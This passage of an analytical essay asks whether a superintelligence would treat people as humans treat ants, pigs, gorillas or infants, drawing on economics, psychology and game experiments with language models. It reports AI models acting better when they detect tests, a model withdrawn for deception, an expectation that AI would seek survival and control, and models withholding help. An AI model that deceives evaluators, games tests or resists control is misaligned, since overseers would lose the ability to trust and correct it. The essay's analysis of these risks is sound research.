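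People can't use force to get most of what ants could offer. They can kill the ants and take their crumbs, but that won't clean the pipes. Grace thinks trade fails because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. A superintelligence could talk to us, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle. Even if most of its ideas were beyond us, a useful deal might need only simple ones. For example, people and ants would both gain if we could tell the ants that we would give them a plate of honey for leaving the house.

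Grace's version of this message also offers not to slaughter the ants. That offer is a threat, and if it were effective enough, people could keep the honey. Slave owners could force people to work partly because their victims understood orders and threats. Communication therefore makes trade possible, but it also makes forced labour easier. People don't always need an agreement to benefit from a weaker creature. As Grace notes, farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400.

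She accepts that people may eventually have less to offer AI than ants have to offer us, because ants can do things we can't, while an AI might at some point do everything people do. She thinks we might still have niche uses for a while, since AI systems could become very powerful before they replace every human skill. She also considers the objection that a creature that can't communicate is useless, so our treatment of ants still shows how the powerful treat the useless. She partly agrees, but thinks the inability to communicate makes ants unusually useless, since even an unskilled creature can move out of the way if it understands us.

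Van Belle suggests that people could offer a superintelligence their embodied experience, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal, which a machine might be unable to reproduce. He admits that the superintelligence might value us for something less flattering, as some people value rhinoceroses for their horns, which puts the animals in danger.

#### Comparative advantage

People can trade with an AI even if they aren't better than it at anything. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. Suppose a machine and a woman can each make circuit boards or clean solar panels, and both want more circuit boards and more clean panels.

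| | Boards made in a day | Panels cleaned in a day | Boards given up to clean one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Woman | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The machine is a thousand times better than she is at making boards but only twenty times better at cleaning panels. In the time it takes to clean one panel, it could make ten boards. If it gives her two boards per panel to clean five, it gives up ten boards and saves a twentieth of its day, in which it can make 50. It gains 40 boards, and she gets ten for a day's work instead of the one she could have made herself.

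Any price between 0.2 and 10 boards per panel leaves both of them better off than not trading, but the price may be too low for her to live on. Suppose her food and shelter cost the equivalent of 4 boards a day, so she lives comfortably on 10. The machine then learns to build copies of itself, each of which costs 30 boards a day to build and run. A copy can clean 100 panels a day, at 0.3 boards per panel, so the machine will now pay her at most 1.5 boards for five panels. Trade still benefits both of them, since she could make only one board alone, but 1.5 boards doesn't cover her food and shelter, and she starves.

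Her costs could also rise. If the machine can earn more from solar panels on a field than a farmer earns from wheat, it may outbid the farmer for the land, making food more expensive. Even the original machine would pay at most 50 boards for her day's work, so it couldn't profitably keep her alive if her food and shelter cost 60 boards a day.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, as engines took over their work. He remarks that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, and someone with a good income from property can survive after her labour becomes worthless, but only while the stronger party respects her property.

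#### When the stronger party can take

Comparative advantage assumes that each side can refuse a deal and keep what it has. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) drops this assumption by adapting the "jungle economy" of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In a jungle economy, agents are ranked by power, and a more powerful agent can take everything a less powerful one has. If an AI is the most powerful agent, people keep something only if the AI wants less than everything available, as a system with a limited goal might.

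*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic about systems that nobody can punish. It draws on research into how lords and governments have treated much weaker subjects. That research suggests that strong agents serve the weak better when they have rivals, when they have a lasting stake in what the weak produce, and when the weak can trade on credit.

Rivalry helps because a ruler who takes too much may lose subjects to a less greedy one. A lasting stake helps because a ruler who intends to stay gains more if his subjects can keep producing. Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 50 to live and plant again. A raider who will never return takes all 100. A ruler who stays and takes 50 a year has 150 after three years, and the villagers are still farming. For the same reason, a system whose only goal was to make paperclips might tax people moderately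 if those people were helping to make paperclips.

Selling on advance payment might protect a weaker party even from a stronger one that would otherwise steal. If villagers keep their barns empty and grow grain only after someone pays for it, a raider finds nothing to take. A patient raider who wants grain has to pay in advance, and then has a reason to keep the villagers alive until the harvest. An impatient one may leave or force them to work.

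All of these protections require people to produce more than the resources they consume would produce in their best other use. If the ruler had robots that could grow 1,000 sacks on the same land, a lasting interest in the harvest would be a reason to remove the villagers. Rivals would also have no reason to compete for the villagers, and nobody would pay them in advance. So trade may protect people while AI systems are powerful but still need them, and stop protecting them later. People would do well to use that period to secure some other protection.

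### Does power make people less considerate?

Once the weaker party has no leverage, the outcome depends on how much the stronger one cares, and having power might make it care less. Psychologists have studied this in people by, for example, making a student the boss for an hour. That gives the student more power but not more intelligence, so these experiments don't show what greater intelligence does.

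In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked 57 students to remember either a time when they had power over someone (the high-power group) or a time when someone had power over them (the low-power group). The high-power group also divided some lottery tickets between themselves and another person. All the students then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. In the high-power group, 33% drew it to read correctly from their own point of view, and so backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% in the low-power group. In other experiments, people who had thought about having power were worse at allowing for what someone else didn't know and at recognizing emotions from faces.

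The forehead result has not held up well. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), Ebersole and colleagues repeated ten psychological experiments with 2,696 participants from 20 university pools, and the effect of power on perspective-taking did not replicate. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) had already contradicted the result about emotions, finding that people in positions of power read others more accurately. Even if power did reliably have this kind of effect, it would mainly affect the powerful person's estimate of the harm, h. For example, a manager who fails to notice that her employee is upset might care a great deal if he told her.

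*Power, Distress, and Compassion* (van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues, 2008) is closer to a test of concern. In pairs, 118 students told each other about events that had caused them great suffering. Students who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion as their partners became more upset, and measurements of their heart activity suggested that they were regulating their emotions more. But van Kleef and colleagues measured the students' sense of power rather than assigning it, so the relationship could run the other way, with people who are less easily upset by others coming to feel more powerful. The study doesn't seem to have had a multi-site replication.

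In *Less Power or Powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can punish a low offer by rejecting it. When a rejection would do less damage, proposers offered less, as one would expect of people who give only what they must. But when the other player had no power at all, offers went up again. Handgraaf and colleagues attribute this to proposers feeling responsible for someone completely at their mercy.

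This is a little encouraging for Hume's weak creatures, because it suggests that losing all leverage can make others kinder. But the proposers were dividing small sums with people like themselves, and they had the feelings Hume called humanity. They would have been less generous if a fair offer had cost them their savings. Experiments in which unequal AI models bargain with each other are more relevant to machines, and they can vary capability itself.

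### Meeting someone stronger

An agent with nothing to fear from the weak may still have something to fear from agents stronger than itself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) describes a related rule, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributes to the statistician I. J. Good and paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge couldn't find where Good had written it, but clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s. It doesn't appear in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an early essay about machines that could design better machines.

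I. J. Good proposed that agents treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said most of his friends didn't believe it, because its "game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". If a superintelligence spares humanity, humanity can't return the favor. Some stronger agent would have to do so, and it isn't clear why it would.

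Van Belle's principle about successors is a version of the same rule, though he offers no empirical evidence for it. He calls it "recurprocity", from "recursive" and "reciprocity", because each successor may in turn hope for good treatment from the next system.

Some arithmetic can show what such a machine would have to believe. Suppose it cares only about itself and would gain 1 unit by harming people. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it will one day be at the mercy of a stronger agent, which would cost it 1,000 units if the agent treated it badly. If sparing people made good treatment 2 percentage points more likely, it would be worth

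0.10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2

so the machine should spare them. If sparing people made good treatment only half a percentage point more likely, it would be worth 0.5, and the machine should go ahead with the harm. Merely expecting to meet a stronger agent isn't enough. The machine also has to believe that its treatment of the weak will make a difference to how that agent treats it.

The stronger agent, when deciding whether to cooperate with the machine, might judge its character by how it had treated people who had no power over it. An employer may similarly learn more from how an applicant treats a waiter than from how polite he is to her. So the machine could lose a potential partner by harming people, even if its victims could not punish it. But the stronger agent would have to know what the machine had done and have some use for a trustworthy partner. If it could take whatever it wanted from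 the machine, it might not care whether the machine was trustworthy.

An agent stronger than the machine might also be kind because it feared someone stronger still, but its kindness needn't depend on how the machine had behaved. If it was kind to everyone weaker, it would treat the machine well even if the machine had harmed people. The machine would have a reason to spare us if the stronger agent was kind only to those who had been kind, but the machine would need evidence that stronger agents followed that policy rather than another, such as rewarding whoever had gathered the most resources.

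The prospect of a successor is a particularly doubtful reason for a superintelligence to treat humans well. If it builds its own successor, it can try to give it the goal of looking after its predecessor, which is more direct than being nice to humans and hoping the successor follows the example. It might also avoid having a successor. Good suggested in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself. A machine that remained the most powerful agent through such improvements would expect no superior on Earth, though it couldn't rule out meeting one from elsewhere.

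#### Kindness as evidence

Some people think the machine's choice could matter even if no stronger agent ever learned of it. The blog post *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* applies two theories of rational choice to the Golden Rule. Causal decision theory recommends the action expected to cause the best outcome, while evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, even if the action doesn't cause that outcome.

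Suppose the machine believes that very intelligent agents tend to reason alike. Its decision to spare weaker agents would then be some evidence that stronger agents elsewhere have decided the same. If that evidence raises its estimate of the chance that they will spare it by 2 percentage points, an evidential reasoner uses the earlier calculation and spares people. A causal reasoner with the same beliefs harms people, because its choice doesn't affect what the stronger agents do and so it gives the 2 points no value.

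Even an evidential reasoner would find it hard to estimate how strong the correlation is. Two copies of the same program facing the same choice will probably choose the same way, but a machine trained on human writing may have little in common with a mind that developed around another star. Philosophers also disagree about whether such evidence is ever a good reason to act, and a superintelligence might take either side.

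In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that the universe may contain powerful agents whose preferences or agreements amount to norms, and that we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that conforms to them. If those norms protected weaker agents, a self-interested machine that knew this might have a reason to spare people. But the norms might favour whichever minds make the best use of resources. Bostrom warns that it may be objectionable and unwise to care only about the human species or to insist that our own norms must always prevail.

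The rule is most likely to work if sparing people takes very few resources. If an AI at peace would give up only a billionth of its resources by sparing humanity, as Christiano estimated, even a remote chance of reward from a stronger agent could be enough. But an equally remote chance that a stronger agent would penalize the AI for sparing us would cancel that out. A purely self-interested AI would therefore need some reason to think the stronger agents it might meet are more likely to reward it for sparing us than to punish it.

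## What comparisons with ants, animals and children can predict

Nobody has seen how an agent far more intelligent than humans treats them, so predictions about superintelligence often rely on how people treat less intelligent creatures. Whether this is good evidence depends on what a good argument by analogy requires.

### What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument by analogy concludes that two things alike in some known ways are also alike in another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the Sun and spin on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that living creatures inhabit them too. Mars has all these features but, as far as anyone knows, no inhabitants, because orbiting the Sun, spinning and having moons aren't enough to produce life.

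The pharmacologist Schaumann had more success in 1934, when he was testing drugs against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, was chemically similar to morphine and made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and later tests on animals and people showed that it did. The similar chemistry made it reasonable to suspect that the mechanism behind the tail curling would also relieve pain.

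The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) discusses the conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse set for a good analogy. The shared feature has to be causally related to the outcome in the familiar case, and the new case can't have a known difference that removes something essential to that relation. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is too strict, because a strong correlation can be enough. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He couldn't say why they should, so he proposed an experiment.

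The comparison with ants has the same form as these arguments. The argument is that people are far more intelligent than ants and disregard their interests, so a superintelligence far more intelligent than people would disregard ours. Both cases involve a capability gap, but the argument also needs some reason to think that the gap causes the disregard, or at least that the two usually go together. Speakers often leave out this kind of step. About a third of the causal claims were implicit in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed.

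### Does the gap explain how people treat weaker creatures?

If the gap in intelligence explained how we treat other creatures, those about equally far below us would fare about equally well. Ants are only one case, which people usually choose because the outcome is bad, and other comparisons are at least as relevant.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes what he calls the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. According to Information Matters, which discusses Russell's example, mountain gorillas almost went extinct in the 1980s, and conservation has since brought their number to around 1,000.

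The gap in intelligence between people and gorillas has stayed the same since the 1980s, so it can't explain why the gorillas first declined and then recovered. How much people wanted the animals to survive changed, as did the amount they were willing to spend on saving them.

| Weaker party | Capability gap | Source of any concern | Conflict over resources | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
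| Ants | Enormous | Very little | Occasional, as in a kitchen or on a building site | People ignore them, or kill them if they are in the way |
| Mountain gorillas | Large | Rarity, resemblance to people, tourism | People want their forest for farming | Near-extinction, then a partial recovery |
| Pigs | Large | Some sympathy, some legal protection | People want to eat them | People slaughter about 1.5 billion a year |
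| Pet dogs | Large | Affection and company | Modest costs for food and vets | Owners feed them and treat their illnesses |
| Infants | Large, but usually temporary | Attachment, custom and law | Heavy demands on sleep, time and money | Parents usually protect them at great cost |

Pigs and dogs are the most useful pair to compare. No agreed scale measures their intelligence, but any difference between them is small compared with the gap between either and a person. Yet many people who pay for a dog's surgery also eat pork. The difference in treatment comes from what these people want, since they love the dog and like the taste of the pig. People also adjust their view of an animal's mind to suit what they want to eat, as earlier sections described.

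Infants are a stronger example. A newborn is worse than an adult pig at nearly everything, including walking and finding food, and it burdens its parents far more than an anthill burdens a builder, but they look after it anyway. In the weighing rule, B is large because the parents would have much more money and sleep without the child, but w is larger still.

Parents may care for infants partly because infants will grow up to match them in intelligence, but parents also devote themselves to severely disabled children who never will. Infants are also human, and people care about their own kind. This kinship explains the care better than the gap in intelligence does. A machine would not be kin to people, so parental care gives them little reason to hope that it would treat them similarly.

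#### Slaughter and welfare law

The overall human record is mixed too. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, over 70 billion of them chickens. This is roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, although the human population has less than tripled.

The law has moved toward protecting animals' interests. Britain's Parliament passed an early law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and in 2022 it recognized octopuses and lobsters as sentient. The European Union banned bare battery cages for hens from 2012. In 2024 South Korea passed a ban on the dog meat trade, to take effect in 2027, but didn't ban the pork trade. Protection is often weakest for the most numerous animals. The main American law on humane slaughter, for example, doesn't cover chickens.

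The capability gap arguably did grow during this period, since human societies became much better at achieving their goals even if individual people didn't become cleverer. This greater capability let people do more of whatever they already wanted. Refrigeration, antibiotics and selective breeding made chicken cheap, and people ate more of it, but the same societies also became rich enough to pay for mountain gorilla reserves and larger cages.

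### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on artificial neural networks, has proposed the relationship between a mother and her baby as a model for living with superintelligence. According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent*, he rejected the idea of keeping AI systems submissive at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, saying they would be much smarter than people and would find ways around any such arrangement. Hinton also expected any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and get more control.

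Geoffrey Hinton wanted developers to give AI systems "maternal instincts". The only model he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our* reports a later talk in Toronto, where he said that developers must make AIs care more about people than about themselves. He expected that only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

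In October 2026 he returned to the idea at a science festival in Tenerife, explaining that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does because her instinct pushes her to respond. She might wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. According to *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026), an AI that could rewrite its own code should likewise want to keep its concern for people. This applies the earlier argument about goal-content integrity to a system that already cares.

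In the same talk, Hinton said that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't consider chickens worthy of rights. But people give rights to newborns, who can't feed themselves as a hen can, so intelligence can't be the whole reason. Hinton also questioned whether intelligence should determine who deserves more rights, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

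Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, called Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby "the wrong way to frame it", according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether a maternal instinct exists. This second criticism does little to weaken Hinton's proposal, which needs only a carer who gives the baby's interests great weight, whatever produces that concern, and fathers and adoptive parents also get up at night for a crying baby.

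But "controlled" is an exaggeration. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. Hinton's comparison therefore addresses the fear that a superintelligence will treat people like ants, but not the fear that it will overrule them for their own good.

The comparison also begins with a mother who already loves her child, whereas people would have to create an AI that cares about them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reproduces a less reassuring example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adults he can trust, so he must hire one to run it until he grows up. Many apply because the prize is so large. A selfish applicant can behave well in interviews and work trials, so the boy can't tell who really cares about his interests.

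Hinton jokingly calls this difficulty the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. An AI system that detected a test might similarly behave better until the test was over. He has said he doesn't know exactly how to build maternal concern into a machine. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026), researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would consistently put human safety first.

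### What the comparisons do establish

These cases rule out some reassuring claims about superintelligence. Chicken farmers, like Hawking's builders, do enormous harm without hatred. People have kept billions of hens in cages, so intelligence doesn't automatically bring consideration for the weak. But the European Union banned the barest cages, so treatment can improve even when the gap in intelligence doesn't narrow.

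A large gap in intelligence can let the stronger party disregard the weaker one's interests, but it doesn't cause the disregard. The stronger party's motives matter more when the gap is large, because the weaker one usually has little leverage. A pig's life, for example, depends almost entirely on whether its owner runs a farm or a sanctuary. A large gap can make the outcome much worse or much better, so its size is less useful for predicting what will happen.

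All this assumes that the machine has power over people. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison makes listeners picture helplessness without establishing which capacities would produce it. He wants anyone who uses the comparison to say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who might oppose it.

Intelligence alone isn't power. People dominate gorillas because they have guns, chainsaws and roads and can organize in large numbers, which took many generations of accumulated work as well as intelligence. AI Impacts makes the related counterargument that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. A chess program is a good example, though it has no plans outside the game. A system that could act on its own, earn money and persuade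 people would be harder to dismiss, but the case for worrying about it would rest on those abilities rather than on the comparison with gorillas.

### Two differences between machines and people

Gorillas' ancestors had no influence over what humans care about. An article in the Taipei Times (2024) says they produced the human line "by pure chance", whereas people are developing AI deliberately. If those ancestors could have chosen which of their offspring bred, and had favoured the ones most attached to gorillas, people might now feel about gorillas as they do about their own children. People did something similar with dogs, but they were always the more intelligent species.

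AI developers can choose what their systems learn from, test how they behave and retrain them before release. Current language models also learn from a great deal of human writing, much of which is about how people ought to treat one another. Ants never had a comparable opportunity to shape humans, which is a substantial reason to doubt that the ant comparison predicts what AI will do.

Deliberate development helps only if it produces the motives the developers want. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than specifying its goals directly, so it may leave the model with goals that nobody chose. In *The Problem*, written for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods.

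Russell is also doubtful, partly because of the training data. He called training on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Human writing includes lullabies and advice on caring for puppies, but also recipes for pork. A system that learned to treat less intelligent beings as people do would still need a way to decide whether to treat people like puppies or like pigs.

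OpenAI recently scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. This is evidence that developers can fail to build the model they intended, but can sometimes notice before release, which gorillas' ancestors could never have done. The Volkswagen effect suggests that such failures may become harder to notice as systems get better at recognizing tests.

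The other difference, ancestry, makes the comparison with parents less reassuring. Human parents descend from people whose children survived, and over a very long time this favoured parents who responded when a baby cried. A machine has no such ancestry, so it lacks something that helps to cause a mother's care. Hesse's conditions therefore count against predicting that a superintelligence will care for us as a mother does. Developers do select models that treat users well, but this rewards good behaviour towards customers who can complain. If we could no longer complain, our situation would be closer to the baby's.

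A machine's lack of an evolutionary past also weakens the frightening comparisons. People kill pigs because they enjoy eating them, and they poison ants partly because they dislike insects in their food. A machine has neither motive. It might want our land or energy for some other purpose, as an earlier section explained, but that prediction comes from an argument about open-ended goals, and the way people treat pigs adds little support to it.

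Deliberate training is the more important of the two differences for prediction, because it could give a machine either something like a parent's concern, without the evolutionary history that produced it in parents, or a harmful goal that no animal has ever had.

### Possibilities and forecasts

People who use these comparisons can reply that they never meant them as forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy might show that a conclusion has some probability, or only that it is worth taking seriously. Charles Darwin compared natural selection with the work of animal breeders. He said the comparison made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", so he tested it against a large number of facts. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* similarly separates predictive from conceptual uses of analogy.

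*Analogy bank for AI safety* similarly defends simple comparisons, which mostly serve to show that something with a certain property exists. For instance, one might mention cigarettes to someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what always happens. The flooded anthill therefore refutes the claim that only a malicious agent would destroy others, and a mother who cares for her baby refutes the claim that far more intelligent agents always disregard weaker ones.

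In September 2026, Russell said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could make them extinct, because they can't comprehend nuclear weapons. This is a good reply to anyone who feels safe merely because they can't imagine how a superintelligence would defeat us. But it isn't evidence that one will, because chimpanzees also can't comprehend the wildlife reserves that humans create to protect them.

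The defence works as long as the speaker claims only a possibility, but the choice of animal can suggest more. Hinton has also compared AI to a cute tiger cub, and said that people should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. A puppy is also cute and grows up, so choosing a tiger assumes an answer about what the adult animal will want. The tiger isn't more intelligent than its owner, so the comparison is about strength and motives rather than a gap in intelligence.

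Hinton's advice can still be sound, since it is sensible to check for a serious danger before knowing how likely it is. But how much to sacrifice for safety depends on the likelihood, which nobody could work out from how tigers or mothers behave. When he was asked in Toronto about the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years, Hinton said such predictions are difficult but "optimistically" put it below 15%.

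## How AI systems have treated weaker agents and people

Language models already bargain with one another, divide up points and money, and answer questions about whose life to save. Researchers can therefore measure some of what people can only guess from comparisons with ants and babies. It would be most useful to know whether w, the weight an agent gives to others' interests, falls as models become more capable.

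An ideal experiment would make one system more capable without changing anything else, then measure how much it would give up to spare someone who couldn't retaliate. Existing studies fall short of this because companies usually change a model's training along with its capability, so a difference between an old model and a new one could come from either. The models are also far from superintelligent, so any trend among them might not continue in more capable systems.

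### Games with points

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used games that economists designed for people. In their public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes gets 50 points back, and the other three get 50 each. Keeping the points leaves her with 50 more and the others with 150 fewer in total. Under the weighing rule, a player who cares only about points and expects no penalty keeps them if w is below a third.

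Li and Shirado had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single round 100 times. It contributed in 96% of the trials when it answered without reasoning first, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. In another test, asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%.

They then compared models from four companies with "reasoning" counterparts, which work through a problem before they answer. They added a dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give a partner who has none, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which a gift of 100 points is worth 200 to the partner. Each model played each game 100 times.

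| Model without and with reasoning | Average gift in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50, then 42 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47, then 30 | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49, then 28 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41, then 32 | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

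The dictator game is the most relevant to how models treat weaker agents, because the partner can't reward or punish anyone. All four reasoning models gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts, though they still gave more than a quarter of their points. However, the instructions didn't describe the partner as less intelligent, so the game tests only how models treat a partner without power.

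Li and Shirado also let the models give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%. o1 was less willing to make sacrifices either to help others or to punish them, which fits indifference better than hostility. The punishment results were mixed in the DeepSeek and Claude families.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, which could explain part of the gap between them. But the comparisons of GPT-4o with and without the 15 reasoning steps, and of Claude 3.7 with thinking on and off, each use a single model. Extra reasoning removed most of GPT-4o's cooperation and hardly any of Claude's. So the effect of reasoning on cooperation varies, and what a model reasons about must matter too. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of steps ended with a reminder to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

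The models may also have misunderstood the task. A language model gains nothing from points, and the instructions set no goal. A model trained on thousands of mathematics problems might treat the higher-scoring option as the correct answer. It would then be solving a puzzle about a selfish player, which reveals little about how it would treat a real person. Li and Shirado suggest a related explanation, tracing reasoning techniques back to programs for poker, a game in which one player can win only what another loses.

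More intelligent people cooperate more when they play the same partners repeatedly, as earlier sections described, but o1 didn't cooperate more than GPT-4o. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 players contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. But Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that there would be more rounds, so o1 had less reason than the human players to build goodwill with its partners.

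Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar split in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pot, which grew by 60% before it was shared. Each copy also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the highest contributor, Llama-3.3-70B, roughly matched the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the original human experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave five or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

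In one of their results, though, a model contributed more when it reasoned more. OpenAI's o3-mini has a setting for how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This comparison is closer to the ideal experiment than the one between o1-mini and Llama, because only the amount of reasoning changes. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once, so the last increase might be due to chance.

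### Newer models

Later studies make it harder to claim that capability reduces cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o was the only exception.

Some of these models behaved differently when given a score for how similar the other player was to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but went back to never cooperating at higher scores. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any score. A model might cooperate with a similar player because it expects them both to choose the same way, as in the evidential version of the Golden Rule. It might instead favour its own kind, which would be bad for people. Neither possibility explains why Claude never cooperated with near-copies of itself.

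In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The models differed little in how well they coordinated and thought several moves ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

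Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Over a similar period, it rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. If greater capability reduced cooperation by itself, Google's models should have become less cooperative too. The companies' different training methods are a more likely cause, although Affonso's data aren't enough to determine which part of the training mattered.

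Affonso suggests that cooperation may rise with capability within a generation of models. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%. But the larger models played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, while the Haiku models also played against other language models. The larger models also played each combination of game and opponent only once. The paper reports a total of 51,906 trials, but its two sets of trials add up to about 57,900.

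Nobody can retaliate after the final round of these games, so the penalty p falls to zero. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, as expected of a player that cooperates only to avoid retaliation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that Claude was still copying its opponent. Across the games, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% of the time after a defection. Even if copying explains the final round, Claude was giving up points for an opponent who could no longer repay it. But the opponent had usually earned this by cooperating earlier, which a party too weak to offer anything couldn't have done.

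Other work on newer models also finds that they respond strongly to a partner's behaviour. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated populations of agents playing repeated games and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. These results are reassuring about dealings between equals, but a far-sighted selfish player would also cooperate with partners who cooperate in return.

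#### Help that costs nothing

When an agent can help others at no loss to itself, the sparing cost B is zero, and even the slightest concern for others should make it help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models in this situation, using a simulated organisation where agents could pass on information that others needed. Some capable models withheld it. An analysis of 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly in favour of withholding help in 39.3% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none of theirs.

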